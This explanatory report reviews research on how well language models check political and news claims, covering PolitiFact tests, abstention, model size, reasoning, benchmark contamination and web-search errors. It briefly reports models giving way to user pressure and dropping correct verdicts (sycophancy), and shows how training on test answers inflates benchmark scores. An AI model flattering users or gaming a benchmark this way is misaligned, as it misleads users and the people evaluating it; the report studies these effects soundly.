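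A simple lookup program could check these claims without a language model by finding the closest summary in the database and returning the verdict attached to it. The right summary ranked first for at least half of the claims and in the top three for 96 percent, so this program would have been right at least half of the time and perhaps nearly always. GPT-4o, given six summaries, was right on 86 percent of the claims. The test didn't compare it with a lookup program, so that score doesn't show how much the model's own judgement contributed.

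However, the models did not simply copy, or GPT-4o would have come closer to 98 percent. When it gave a verdict, it was correct 97 percent of the time, averaged over the six possible verdicts, so most of the shortfall must have come from claims on which it declined to give one.

The models had particular trouble with Pants on Fire claims. Even the best set-up, GPT-4o with summaries and search, gave that verdict to only 64 percent of the claims that deserved it, compared with at least 93 percent for every other verdict. It also used the label False too often, so it probably rated many of the ridiculous claims just False. That mistake would barely mislead a reader, but the scoring counts it as completely wrong.

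### Declining at the wrong time

The prompt told models to answer "Not enough information" if the summaries were not relevant to the claim. A model that followed this instruction would have abstained whenever the right summary was missing and given a verdict otherwise. Across all the runs with summaries, the right one was missing for about 3 percent of claims, but models abstained on roughly 10 percent, so most abstentions must have come when the model had the right summary. DeVerna and colleagues also found that models often gave a verdict when the right summary was missing.

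This standard is slightly harsh, because PolitiFact has checked many similar statements, and a summary about a different claim may sometimes have contained the answer. The models were also somewhat sensitive to missing evidence. They abstained nearly twice as often on Pants on Fire claims, for which the software was less likely to find the right summary. Still, a user could not have relied on the models to signal when they lacked the necessary information.

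### Using evidence also takes capability

The weakest model in the study, the smallest Llama, provides the clearest evidence that accuracy depends on more than access to the correct verdict. Its prompt almost always contained that verdict, but with six summaries the model matched PolitiFact on only 41 percent of the claims and scored 0.38. Nine summaries raised the score to 0.44.

Size mattered far more when the models had summaries to read. From the smallest Llama model to the largest, scores rose by 0.06 when the models worked alone, but by 0.46 with six summaries, from 0.38 to 0.84. DeVerna and colleagues note this pattern and suggest that larger models make better use of good evidence. The advantage levelled off beyond a certain point, with GPT-4o mini scoring 0.89 and GPT-4o 0.90. A reasonably strong model can easily find the matching summary and read its label, so this test can't show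 whether further gains in capability would help with harder evidence.

A better test would give models PolitiFact's evidence without its conclusions. Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya (2025) came close to this in *Recon, Answer, Verify*. They merged PolitiFact's Pants on Fire verdict into False and took 2,982 claims, split almost equally among the five resulting verdicts. They then deleted by hand every sentence in the fact-checking articles that gave away the verdict or commented on the claim, such as a remark that a photo was "being mischaracterized". This shortened the articles by about 18 percent.

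Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, scored 0.57 with the full articles and 0.32 with the edited ones. A large part of its apparent skill had come from reading the fact-checker's conclusions. The editing may also have removed some real evidence, which would have made the drop larger. But when three people labelled 200 of the claims, their labels agreed well with PolitiFact's, scoring 0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests that the remaining evidence was usually enough for a careful person to judge a claim.

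The score also depended on how the model used the evidence. Shukla and colleagues built a system in which the same Llama model writes up to ten simple questions about the claim, answers each from the article, and only then chooses a verdict. This system scored 0.42 on the edited articles, compared with 0.32 for the model answering directly. Without any articles, it scored 0.26. Even with both the articles and the questions, the model scored far below the 0.9 that stronger models reached with PolitiFact's verdicts in the prompt.

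Ordinary web pages helped even less in *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*, by Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues. They gave Llama models the first ten search results for each of 17,856 PolitiFact claims, after blocking well-known fact-checking sites and results that mentioned fact-checks. With five possible verdicts, the search results raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 0.31 to 0.35. Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 when it could find PolitiFact's articles. The comparison is loose, because GPT-4o is a different model and the Llama models received only short extracts from a single search per claim. Still, the size of the gap suggests that much of GPT-4o's gain depended on published fact-checks.

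The models clearly needed access to the right information in these tests. But the tests do not establish DeVerna and colleagues' stronger conclusion that reasoning over the information is not the main problem, because the information included the answer.

### What strict scoring costs a model

The test may also understate how well models perform on their own, because it counted near misses and sensible abstentions as failures.

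The published analysis of abstention covers only the runs with summaries. DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Data*, released the files behind the study, so other researchers could count the abstentions of models working alone. The published scores allow a rough estimate of abstention's effect on GPT-4o. When the model gave a verdict, it was right 41 percent of the time, averaged over the six verdicts, and abstaining doesn't lower that figure. If it had answered every claim it skipped, and had been as accurate on those as on the rest, its macro F1 would probably have risen from 0.26 to no more than about 0.4. It would probably have done worse on the claims it skipped. Abstention may have lowered the model's score considerably, but it does not explain why most of the verdicts it did give were wrong.

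The best evidence on near misses comes from Sahitaj and colleagues, who scored Llama models with five, three and two possible verdicts and did not let them abstain. The table shows scores for Llama 3.3 70B without search results. The last column shows how far the model's score rose from a random guesser's score toward a perfect one.

| Possible verdicts | Random guessing | Llama 3.3 70B alone | Distance covered from guessing to perfect |
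|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 0.20 | 0.31 | 14 percent |
| Three | 0.33 | 0.52 | 29 percent |
| Two | 0.50 | 0.72 | 44 percent |

The model did better with coarser verdicts, even after allowing for the easier task. It often placed a claim on roughly the right side of the scale but missed the exact label. These models are therefore more useful for judging whether a claim is broadly true than the six-label scores suggest. But the model was still far from reliable on the two-label task.

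Giving credit for near misses can also inflate the score of a model that gives most claims the same verdict. The smallest Llama model in DeVerna and colleagues' test would gain a lot because it calls most claims Mostly False, which is one step away from both Half True and False.

### What claims with published fact-checks can show

Every claim in the test already had a PolitiFact article, so the runs with search or summaries mainly measure whether a model can find and use an existing fact-check. That was probably easier in the test than it would be in practice, because the software searched with PolitiFact's wording of the claim and the speaker's name, while a real user might paraphrase the claim or leave out who said it.

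DeVerna and colleagues did not test breaking news separately, and they acknowledge that models may do worse on it. They also used only one fact-checker, from one country, so the scores may not carry over to other fact-checkers or countries. Companies can change their models at any time, which makes the test hard to repeat exactly.

Testing on old claims can overstate a system's accuracy even when the system never sees a fact-check. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, showed this with AVeriTeC, a public dataset of real claims and web evidence. They excluded pages from fact-checking sites and dated the remaining pages. Accuracy was 78 percent when they limited the evidence to pages known to be at least as old as the claim, and 84 percent when they included later pages. About half of that gain came from hindsight itself, and the rest arose because the date limit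 left many claims with little or no evidence.

A model without search can also have hindsight, because its training text may describe what happened after someone made the claim. To test for this, Lu and Setiawan asked Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, to judge 2,554 claims from the same dataset, first as written and then with the names removed. The share of true claims it labelled true fell from 42 to 13 percent. Overall accuracy fell only from 71 to 68 percent, because most of the claims were false and the model labelled even more of them false without the names.

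They interpret the fall as a sign that the model had memorised outcomes. An older control model, which could not have learned what happened later, did not show the same fall. But nobody could check a claim that some unnamed country has developed a vaccine. The result shows that the model needed to recognise the event, but not whether it remembered a verdict or simply knew what had happened.

Models working alone on PolitiFact's archive may also have seen some of the verdicts in training, so even their low scores could overstate how well they would judge a claim that nobody had written about. DeVerna and colleagues found similar scores for claims from different years, which gives no sign of a large effect from this exposure, but most of the claims were old enough that fact-checks of them could have been in the training text.

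### Tests on newer models

The closest thing to a repeat of the fifteen-model test on 2026 models is part of *From Leniency to Suspicion*, in which AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) studied whether models are more likely to disbelieve a post when its author has a low-status job. In October 2026 they tested seven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the older GPT-4o, on 800 PolitiFact claims. As part of that work, they measured how well the models judged the claims with no information about the author.

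The task was much easier than DeVerna and colleagues' test. AlDahoul and Zaki used only claims that PolitiFact had rated True, Mostly True, False or Pants on Fire, leaving out the two middle verdicts. The models had to answer true or false. The claims came from a dataset published in 2018, so all had been public for years. But the models had no web search, and the researchers turned reasoning off or set it low.

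The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's success rates on true and false claims. Random guessing scores 0.50. The seven models' scores ranged from 0.62 (GPT-5.4 mini) to 0.79 (Gemini 3.8 Flash). Even the best model got about one in five clear-cut claims wrong, averaged across true and false claims.

GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which both scored 0.63, labeled 68 to 70 percent of the true claims false. Together, these figures imply that they correctly labeled more than 90 percent of the false claims. The prompt may partly explain this lean toward "false", since it told the models that they were helping a fact-checking team and asked for a single word. But anyone who used either model this way would still see most true statements by politicians marked as false.

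These scores show that newer models working alone, without long reasoning, were still unreliable on old claims in October 2026. The scores do not measure how well the same models would do with search and full reasoning, or whether they have improved on the middle verdicts.

*LiveFact* (2026), a benchmark built from recent news, tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, on 1,390 false claims from November 2025 and gave it evidence that explicitly contradicted them. The model called 83 percent of the claims fake and only three real. In nearly all the other cases it declined to give a definite verdict. GPT-4o had made the same kind of error with PolitiFact's summaries. It was almost always right when it gave a verdict, but it too often gave none. Withholding a verdict is safer than endorsing a false claim, but it can still do harm. In the 2024 experiment with American readers, belief in a false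 headline rose when ChatGPT said it was unsure.

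## Model size, newer generations and reasoning in other tests

DeVerna and colleagues found that larger models and reasoning models checked PolitiFact claims only slightly better than others when they worked alone. Other researchers have compared models on different claims, in other languages and with fewer labels. Several found bigger gains, but the size often depended on how they counted an answer such as "probably false".

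### Larger models make fewer mistakes but give fewer verdicts

The best evidence for scaling comes from *Scaling Truth*, in which Qazi, Khan and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 5,000 claims in 47 languages. The models ranged from Meta's Llama 2, in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and its early reasoning model o1-preview. None had a search tool or any documents. The claims dated from 2009 to 2023, and the researchers kept only those that fact-checkers had rated simply true or false.

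Three of the four prompts imitated what an ordinary user might type, such as "Is this true?", in the language of the claim. The fourth told the model in English to act as a professional fact-checker. The researchers sorted the replies into True, False and Other, and counted any reply with a hedge, such as "probably" or "partly", as Other.

GPT-4o was right up to 89 percent of the time when it gave a firm verdict, but it gave one on fewer than 40 percent of the claims. The smallest Llama model gave a firm verdict on up to 88 percent and was right about 60 percent of the time. A program that always answered "false" would have done about as well, since 59 percent of the claims were false.

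The table shows roughly what these rates mean for 100 claims. The first two rows are approximate because their rates may come from different prompts.

| Model | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts | No firm verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53 | 35 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 36 or fewer | about 4 | 60 or more |
| o1-preview | 60 | 12 | 28 |

GPT-4o misled the user far less often than the small Llama model did. But the small model would have scored higher if the researchers had counted every hedge as a failure, as DeVerna and colleagues did with abstentions. Whether size appears to help or hurt can therefore depend on how the same answers are scored.

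Qazi and colleagues compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overrate themselves. The comparison is loose, because how often a model hedges may depend on how its developer trained it to write. The fact-checker prompt told models to answer True or False only when "absolutely certain", yet the smaller models gave firm verdicts more often with that prompt than with the everyday prompts.

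The reasoning model, o1-preview, improved on GPT-4o mainly by giving a verdict more often. When it gave one, it was right 84 percent of the time, which was not significantly different from GPT-4 or GPT-4o. The researchers ran it only with the fact-checker prompt because checking 1,000 claims cost about $89 at November 2024 prices, compared with about $2 for GPT-4o.

Most of the models were less accurate on claims about the Global South than on claims about richer countries. Accuracy was 6 to 12 percent lower for five of them, including o1-preview. GPT-4o's was 4 percent lower, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. The overall pattern fits the finding by Smith and colleagues that models recall less about subjects that people have written less about.

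### What GPT-4 added to GPT-3.5

The 2023 test by Quelle and Bovet shows which PolitiFact claims a new generation of models did better on. The figures below are averages over the six verdicts. "Right side" means that the model placed a claim in the correct half of the PolitiFact scale.

| Measure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Right side, model alone | 64 percent | 75 percent |
| Right side, with search | 73 percent | 78 percent |
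| Exact verdict, model alone | 25 percent | 37 percent |
| Exact verdict, with search | 28 percent | 34 percent |

Without search, GPT-4 scored about 12 points higher than GPT-3.5 on both measures. All of its gain in choosing the right side came from claims in the true half of the scale, where the success rate rose from 43 to 67 percent. The two models were almost level on claims in the false half, at 84 and 83 percent, so a test made up only of viral hoaxes would have shown no improvement. GPT-3.5 called too many claims false, and GPT-4 did so less often.

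Search narrowed the gap between the generations. GPT-3.5 with Google did nearly as well as GPT-4 without it at choosing the right side. But search did not help GPT-4 find the exact verdict, perhaps because the snippets it read rarely made clear how much an omission should count.

The choice of labels can reverse the result. Quelle and Bovet counted Half True claims as true. Working alone, GPT-4 put 52 percent of these claims on the true side and GPT-3.5 put 36 percent there, so GPT-4 appears better. Other researchers count Half True as false, and the same answers would then make GPT-4 look worse than GPT-3.5 on those claims.

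### A larger model that did worse

*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) is among the studies that count Half True as false. The researchers asked five models to label each of 61,514 claims "true", "false" or "no verdict", without outside evidence. The claims came from fact-checkers working in 30 languages between 2007 and 2024.

GPT-4o was the most accurate, labelling 73 percent of the claims it judged correctly, but it gave no verdict on 43 percent of the full set. The older GPT-3.5 was right on 69 percent of the claims it judged and gave no verdict on only 17 percent of the set. Out of every 100 claims in the set, GPT-3.5 therefore labelled about 58 correctly and GPT-4o only about 42. GPT-4o is the better choice if avoiding wrong labels matters more than getting as many correct ones as possible.

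In the most surprising result, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 was right 64 percent of the time and the 70-billion version only 55 percent, although the larger one also declined to answer more often. This is weak evidence that larger size reduces accuracy, because Saju and colleagues adjusted the prompt separately for each model, sent claims in batches of different sizes, and ran the small model on their own server but the large one through a commercial service. Any of these differences could have favoured the small model.

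The same study also gives some support to the capability view. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to sort the claims into those stated as facts and those expressed as opinions, and every model did worse on the claims stated as facts. GPT-4o was right on 65 percent of these and GPT-3.5 on 58 percent. On opinions, they were right on 79 and 77 percent. The newer model therefore improved most on the claims where a checker is likely to need specific knowledge. But the two models declined to judge different claims, so part of the improvement may come from GPT-4o skipping the hard ones.

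Saju and colleagues suggest that models do well on opinions because they pick up on tone and plausibility. If so, a model could score well on lurid rumours and still fail on dry claims about budgets. GPT-3.5's error rate was 37 percent on claims about the economy and environment, and 22 percent on claims about health.

### When the system around the model does the work

Models that can draw on evidence need to know less, so being large may be less of an advantage. Vu-Minh, Vo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Benchmarking Evidence-Augmented Large Language Models for Misinformation Fact-Checking*. They ran eight models, including members of Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 families, with and without evidence on 1,267 claims from LIAR, the dataset of PolitiFact statements. The strongest models, such as GPT-4.5, beat older fact-checking software even without evidence. The researchers concluded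 that smaller models might become usable only with a system that retrieves evidence for them. However, LIAR had been public since 2017, so the strongest models may have memorized some of the answers.

*ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) describes a system built around a very small model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B (4 billion parameters). The model plans web searches, summarises each page it finds, combines the summaries, searches again if something is missing, and then gives a verdict. The system discards pages published after the claim so that the model can't simply find a published fact-check of it.

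They tested it on 500 claims from AVeriTeC, which uses four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence and not enough evidence. It reached 76.4 percent, compared with 74.6 percent for GPT-4o with OpenAI's own search tool. GPT-4o's search had no date limit and often returned the published fact-check.

Most of the small model's score depended on the system around it. Without evidence, Qwen3-4B got 52 percent right and GPT-4o 53 percent. Both scored below the 61 percent that a program would get by always answering "refuted".

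A version of the system using Qwen3-32B, a model eight times larger, scored 76 percent. Putta and colleagues take this as a sign that good evidence and careful design matter more than size. But they ran the larger model on only 100 claims, which gives a margin of error of about eight points in either direction, so they could easily have missed a useful improvement.

There may also have been little room for improvement. About 15 percent of the claims were labeled as having conflicting or insufficient evidence, and people can reasonably disagree about when those two labels apply. A system that got every supported and refuted claim right but missed all the others would score about 85 percent. A practical ceiling like this keeps good models' scores close together, even when some models are better than others.

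When the researchers put OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini into the same system, it scored only 67 percent on 100 claims. They think this was probably because they had written the prompts for Qwen3. Testing a new model in an existing system may therefore measure how well the old prompts suit it.

*FACT5*, a similar experiment by Chowdhury, Fang and Muresan (2025), mainly tested political claims. They collected 150 statements that fact-checkers had rated between January 2024 and January 2025, most from PolitiFact, and used five ordered verdicts. Their system splits a statement into simple claims, searches the web for each and combines the results. They ran it with Mistral 7B, a small open model, and with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash.

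The researchers gave the model 1 penalty point for a verdict one step away from the fact-checker's, 4 points for two steps and 9 for three. They then averaged the points over all the claims on which the model gave a verdict.

| Model | Average error alone | Average error with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.3 | 1.3 |

With the system, the weaker model, Mistral, made smaller errors than Gemini did alone. When both had the system, Gemini still made smaller errors than Mistral, but the gap was much narrower. The comparison isn't exact, because Gemini answered "unverifiable" on 49 statements and Mistral on only 15.

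A stronger model may still matter for evidence other than text. *SciTrue* (2026) tested recent models on scientific claims, with the evidence supplied. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 97.4 out of 100 on one of the two tasks, which leaves almost no room for a better model to improve on it. The models differed much more when the evidence was a chart or other figure. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 lost only about two points, while an open Qwen model with 30 billion parameters lost 14. A newer model might therefore help check a claim that rests on a chart in a government report, even if it does not help with one that rests on a sentence.

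### What reasoning adds

Researchers can isolate the effect of reasoning by switching it on and off in the same model, as Qwen3 allows. On 100 claims, Putta and colleagues' system scored 75 percent with reasoning at every step and 54 percent without it. This 21-point gain is far larger than the average gain of about 0.06 in macro F1 that DeVerna and colleagues found when models worked alone.

The difference makes sense, because a model with web pages to read can use reasoning to notice problems such as a figure for the wrong year. In the *ClaimCheck* system, switching reasoning off when the model summarised pages or chose the verdict lowered the score by about 10 points, while switching it off when the model planned its searches lowered it by only 4. These smaller differences are uncertain because the test had so few claims, but the overall gain of 21 points is too large to be due to chance.

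Reasoning may also affect which way a model errs. Language models share people's tendency to believe what they are told whether or not it is true, which psychologists call truth-bias. In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, researchers had eight models make 4,800 judgements about whether statements were true. Reasoning models showed less truth-bias than other models but still more than people typically do. Some advanced models, including the reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were good at recognising true statements but poor at catching deceptive ones.

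*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) cites 2025 figures on truth-bias, the tendency to judge statements true. It averaged 59 percent in reasoning models and 71 percent in other models, but the gap varied from model to model. The paper's own experiments tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, and found that reasoning models gave way under pressure about as much as comparable models without reasoning. A model that reaches the right verdict may therefore still drop it when the user objects.

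Models can also be too skeptical of politicians. In Quelle and Bovet's test, GPT-3.5 working alone called 58 percent of the PolitiFact claims false, although only half of the claims came from the false half of the scale. The difference may be partly because people who invent a statement to deceive write differently from politicians who exaggerate.

Reasoning models can also score badly for purely technical reasons. *LiveFact*, the benchmark built from recent news, first limited every answer to 128 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b reached this limit before giving a verdict and scored about 20 percent. With 1,024 tokens it scored 82 percent, close to the best result in the test.

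### Newer models on recent news

*LiveFact* is also one of the few studies to compare successive models on events that happened after most of them were trained. Its first edition covers 737 news events from November 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 4,392 claims about them, which the researchers checked by hand. About a third are real, a third fake and a third ambiguous, meaning that the evidence isn't enough to tell whether they are real or fake. The models received news items about each event and chose one of the three labels for each claim, so random guessing would score about 33 percent.

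The table gives accuracy when the evidence ran to three days after the event made headlines.

| Family | Models, in order of size or release | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 4B, 30B, 235B | 65, 77, 82 percent |
| Llama (Meta) | 3.1 8B, 3.3 70B | 50, 70 percent |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | 20B, 120B | 67, 82 percent |
| GPT (OpenAI) | GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | 74, 81, 77 percent |

Within each open family, the larger model did clearly better. This supports scaling more strongly than most tests of models working alone do, and it contradicts the odd result for Llama in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*. Size predicted scores poorly across families, though. DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, scored 64 percent, slightly below the smallest Qwen model in the table.

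GPT-5.2 came out a month after GPT-5.1 and scored lower, possibly because it sometimes didn't say whether a claim was real or fake. Of the 1,390 fake claims, it called 147 ambiguous and returned a blank answer on another 83, which the researchers attribute to safety filters reacting to subjects such as war. These answers made up nearly all of its mistakes on the fake claims, and the scoring treated them as no better than calling a fake claim real.

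Some of the 147 may not have been mistakes. The researchers' own examples show that fake and ambiguous claims can be hard to tell apart. In November 2025, damage to a spacecraft left three Chinese astronauts stranded on their space station. The claim that a leaked bulletin showed they had used 65 percent of their emergency oxygen was labelled fake. Another claim, that China had delayed a docking by 45 minutes to coincide with the evening news, was labelled ambiguous. A careful reader who found neither detail in the coverage might well call both ambiguous.

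A new generation can also improve without learning any new facts. AlDahoul and Zaki compared six families of open models before and after post-training, the stage in which a developer teaches a model to follow instructions and answer questions. In every family, the models were better at separating true PolitiFact claims from false ones after post-training. The gain depended on the developer's method. Two teams post-trained the same version of Llama 3.1 70B, and its score on the researchers' measure rose from 0.85 to 1.27 with Meta's training and to 1.40 with an open recipe called Tülu 3. Size and basic knowledge stayed the same, so comparing parameter counts alone would not have revealed the cause.

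### How contamination can look like progress

The hardest problem in all of these comparisons is contamination, the presence of a test's answers in a model's training data. Fact-checks are public, and popular datasets such as LIAR collect thousands of them. Newer models' training data may include more of these fact-checks, and larger models memorize more of their training data, so both would tend to score higher on old claims even if they were no better at weighing evidence.

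*LiveFact* showed how large the effect could be by deliberately contaminating three models. Each model received extra training on a mixture in which 30 percent of the examples were test questions with their answers.

| Model | Accuracy on the test | Accuracy with names changed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50 percent | 49 percent |
| Llama 3.1 8B, contaminated | 96 percent | 83 percent |
| Qwen3 30B | 77 percent | 71 percent |
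| Qwen3 30B, contaminated | 99.9 percent | 85 percent |

If Meta had released the contaminated Llama as a new generation, it would appear to have gained 46 points, more than twice the difference between the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models in the same test. It would also have beaten an uncontaminated Qwen model nearly thirty times its size. But it would be no larger, and there would be no reason to expect such a gain on next month's news.

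Changing the names in the claims and evidence, such as replacing "Trump" with "Wannetta", lowered scores much more for the contaminated models than for the originals. But with the names changed, the contaminated Llama still scored 34 points higher than the original, so this check would not have removed most of the false improvement. Real contamination is usually much milder, because a fact-check is a tiny part of a model's training text and the developer doesn't train the model on it repeatedly.

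Researchers often look for contamination by comparing a model's accuracy on claims from before and after its training cutoff, but their results conflict. Qazi and colleagues found that accuracy fell somewhat on later claims, and that the larger models did worse on them even when hedged answers counted as acceptable. Quelle and Bovet found no sudden drop for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Saju and colleagues found that GPT-4o did better on later claims, scoring 80 percent compared with 73 percent on earlier ones.

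These comparisons are hard to interpret because the kinds of claims may also change over time. If fact-checkers chose more obvious hoaxes in 2024 than in 2015, the later claims would be easier to judge. A claim made after the training cutoff may also concern an older event, and OpenAI has sometimes updated its models with newer material. Similar scores before and after the cutoff are therefore only weak evidence that a model has not memorised old verdicts.

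### Few tests use new political claims

The obvious solution is to test the latest models on claims politicians made after the models were trained, but very few published tests from 2026 do this. *LiveFact* uses recent events, but a language model wrote its claims. AlDahoul and Zaki tested 2026 models, but on old PolitiFact claims.

*VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that draws on fact-checks by 104 organisations in 54 languages. It adds new claims every three months, so some are always too recent for a model to have learned. The researchers found that models did worse on claims published after their training cutoff, which suggests that older tests overstate how well models perform.

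The benchmark covers every subject that fact-checkers write about, including doctored images and videos, so its scores don't measure political fact-checking alone. Because fact-checkers mostly choose claims that turn out to be wrong, Rothermel and colleagues had language models rewrite false claims to supply enough true ones. They tried to stop the rewritten claims from standing out, but these may still be easier to recognise than a true statement by a politician.

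Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova (2026) tested five leading models on user-submitted claims instead of public datasets. The 1,000 claims came from Lenz, the fact-checking company that Kosta Jordanov runs. They wanted to know whether the models were interchangeable, so the test provides little evidence about which model was most often right.

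## Search and claims that nobody has checked yet

In DeVerna and colleagues' test, web search helped OpenAI's models largely because they could find PolitiFact's own articles. When someone asks a chatbot about a speech from this morning, no fact-checker has published a verdict yet. The model finished training before the speech, so it has to rely on whatever else it can find online.

The pages a model finds may be poor evidence. Early reports of a speech often repeat what the speaker said without checking it, and the statistics needed to check it may come out weeks later. False stories also have a head start, because inventing one takes far less time than checking it. On their first day, many claims have plenty of questionable sources and few reliable ones. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often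 in that situation, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

### Where a search can go wrong

Suppose a British health minister says at noon, "Hospital waiting lists fell by 50,000 last month." A chatbot that checks the claim by searching the web for "hospital waiting lists" may get articles about an earlier month.

The model then has to choose a source. News sites repeating the minister's figure may rank above the official table in the search results. It also has to read the source correctly. The table might count treatments instead of patients, and one patient can be waiting for several treatments. Finally, the model has to check that what it read addresses the exact claim. If the table covers only England and the minister meant the whole United Kingdom, the table can't confirm the claim even if it shows a fall of 50,000.

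A more capable model might avoid all of these mistakes. But if the official figures for last month aren't out yet, the best possible answer is that nobody outside the government can confirm the claim.

### Six chatbots and the day's news

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) report one of the most thorough tests of chatbots on very recent events. For 14 days in February 2026, they collected the top stories from six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to turn the stories into 2,100 five-option multiple-choice questions about details such as a figure, a date or a place. One question was which city had hosted the second round of peace talks between Ukraine and Russia. Six models answered every question with web search switched on, usually within a day of the story's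 publication.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6 percent |
| Grok 4 | 95.0 percent |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7 percent |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4 percent |
| GPT-5 | 85.0 percent |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0 percent |

These are high scores for events that were only hours old. On RealTimeQA, an earlier test built from weekly news quizzes, the best systems scored about 60 percent in 2022 and in the low 80s by 2024. The two tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but chatbots have clearly become much better at finding the day's news.

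The multiple-choice format overstates the models' accuracy, though. On one day in April, the researchers asked the same questions with and without the five options. Accuracy fell from 87 percent to about 70 percent when the models had to answer in their own words. The strongest models lost least, dropping 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 13 for Grok 4, compared with 22 for GPT-4o mini. People who ask a chatbot about the news don't supply five possible answers, so the lower figures are closer to ordinary use.

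Tests that judged whole answers found many more problems. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found a significant problem in almost half. The company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and reported the results in May 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Grok's figure was nearly 52 percent, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

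Grok was nearly the best model when choosing between five options and the worst when writing answers several paragraphs long. These results are compatible because a long answer has many more places to make a mistake. A score of 95 percent on single details therefore doesn't mean that 95 percent of a chatbot's answers about the news are free of errors.

### Most mistakes began with the search

Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort all 1,497 wrong answers by cause.

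| Cause of the error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The search found nothing useful | 38.8 percent |
| The search found a related source with different details | 32.7 percent |
| The model had the right information but gave its answer in an unusable format | 9.2 percent |
| The model overrode what it had found with its own reasoning | 8.2 percent |
| The model attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place | 4.5 percent |
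| The model misread the right source | 3.3 percent |
| The model confused dates or used old information | 1.8 percent |
| The model dropped a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 1.5 percent |

The first two causes account for more than 70 percent of the errors. Once a model had the right source, it nearly always found the right answer there. The researchers conclude that better search would improve accuracy more than better models would.

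This supports the evidence view, but less strongly than it appears from the percentages. As the researchers acknowledge, the model writes the queries and helps choose the sources. If a chatbot searched for the wrong month's waiting lists, that error would appear in the table as a search failure, although a more capable model might have written a better query. The shares are also approximate, since all three graders agreed on the cause of only about 55 percent of the errors.

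Switching search off lowered the models' accuracy on questions from the BBC's US and Canada service by 31 to 46 percentage points. The models still got 51 to 61 percent right, well above the 20 percent expected from guessing, because many stories involved people and disputes they already knew about. Grok 4 fell furthest, from about 97 percent to 51 percent, so its strong results on new events came from finding the right pages rather than from what it had learned in training.

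The bigger model did not always do better. Gemini 3 Flash, the smaller and cheaper of Google's two models, beat Gemini 3 Pro by about two points. Flash may have had a slight advantage because it had written the questions, though the researchers put that effect at no more than about one point. About 21 percent of Pro's errors came from overriding the evidence it had found, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the other models. That difference amounts to roughly 20 questions, or about half of the gap between Pro and Flash. When an event is surprising, a model that relies on its prior expectations will sometimes do worse than one that reports what it reads.

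Every model did worst in Hindi, with an average accuracy of 79 percent, compared with 89 to 91 percent in the other five languages. The models wrote and understood Hindi well, but their searches often led them to English pages, and they cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. Part of the gap arose because BBC Hindi published more local stories, which the models found harder in every language. The researchers also sent all the questions from US servers, which may have pushed English pages up the results. Even so, a voter in India who asks about a local politician's claim shouldn't expect the accuracy that an American gets on national news.

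### Questions that contain a mistake

People asking about the news often get a detail wrong or unknowingly repeat a false claim. To test how models respond to such errors, Suzgun and colleagues altered one fact in each of 100 questions about North American news. For example, a BBC article reported an estimate by the Center for Progressive Reform that the White House had started or completed 53 percent of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. The altered question asked for the percentage but attributed the estimate to the Heritage Foundation, the think tank behind the plan.

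The altered questions had a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer", which the researchers treated as correct. They also recorded how often each model's reasoning identified the false detail.

| Model | Chose the correct option | Noticed the false detail |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70 percent | 59 percent |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55 percent | 80 percent |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46 percent | 78 percent |
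| GPT-5 | 19 percent | 36 percent |

These four models scored between 88 and 96 percent on unaltered questions from the same days. GPT-5 did barely better than chance on the altered questions and accepted the false detail 64 percent of the time.

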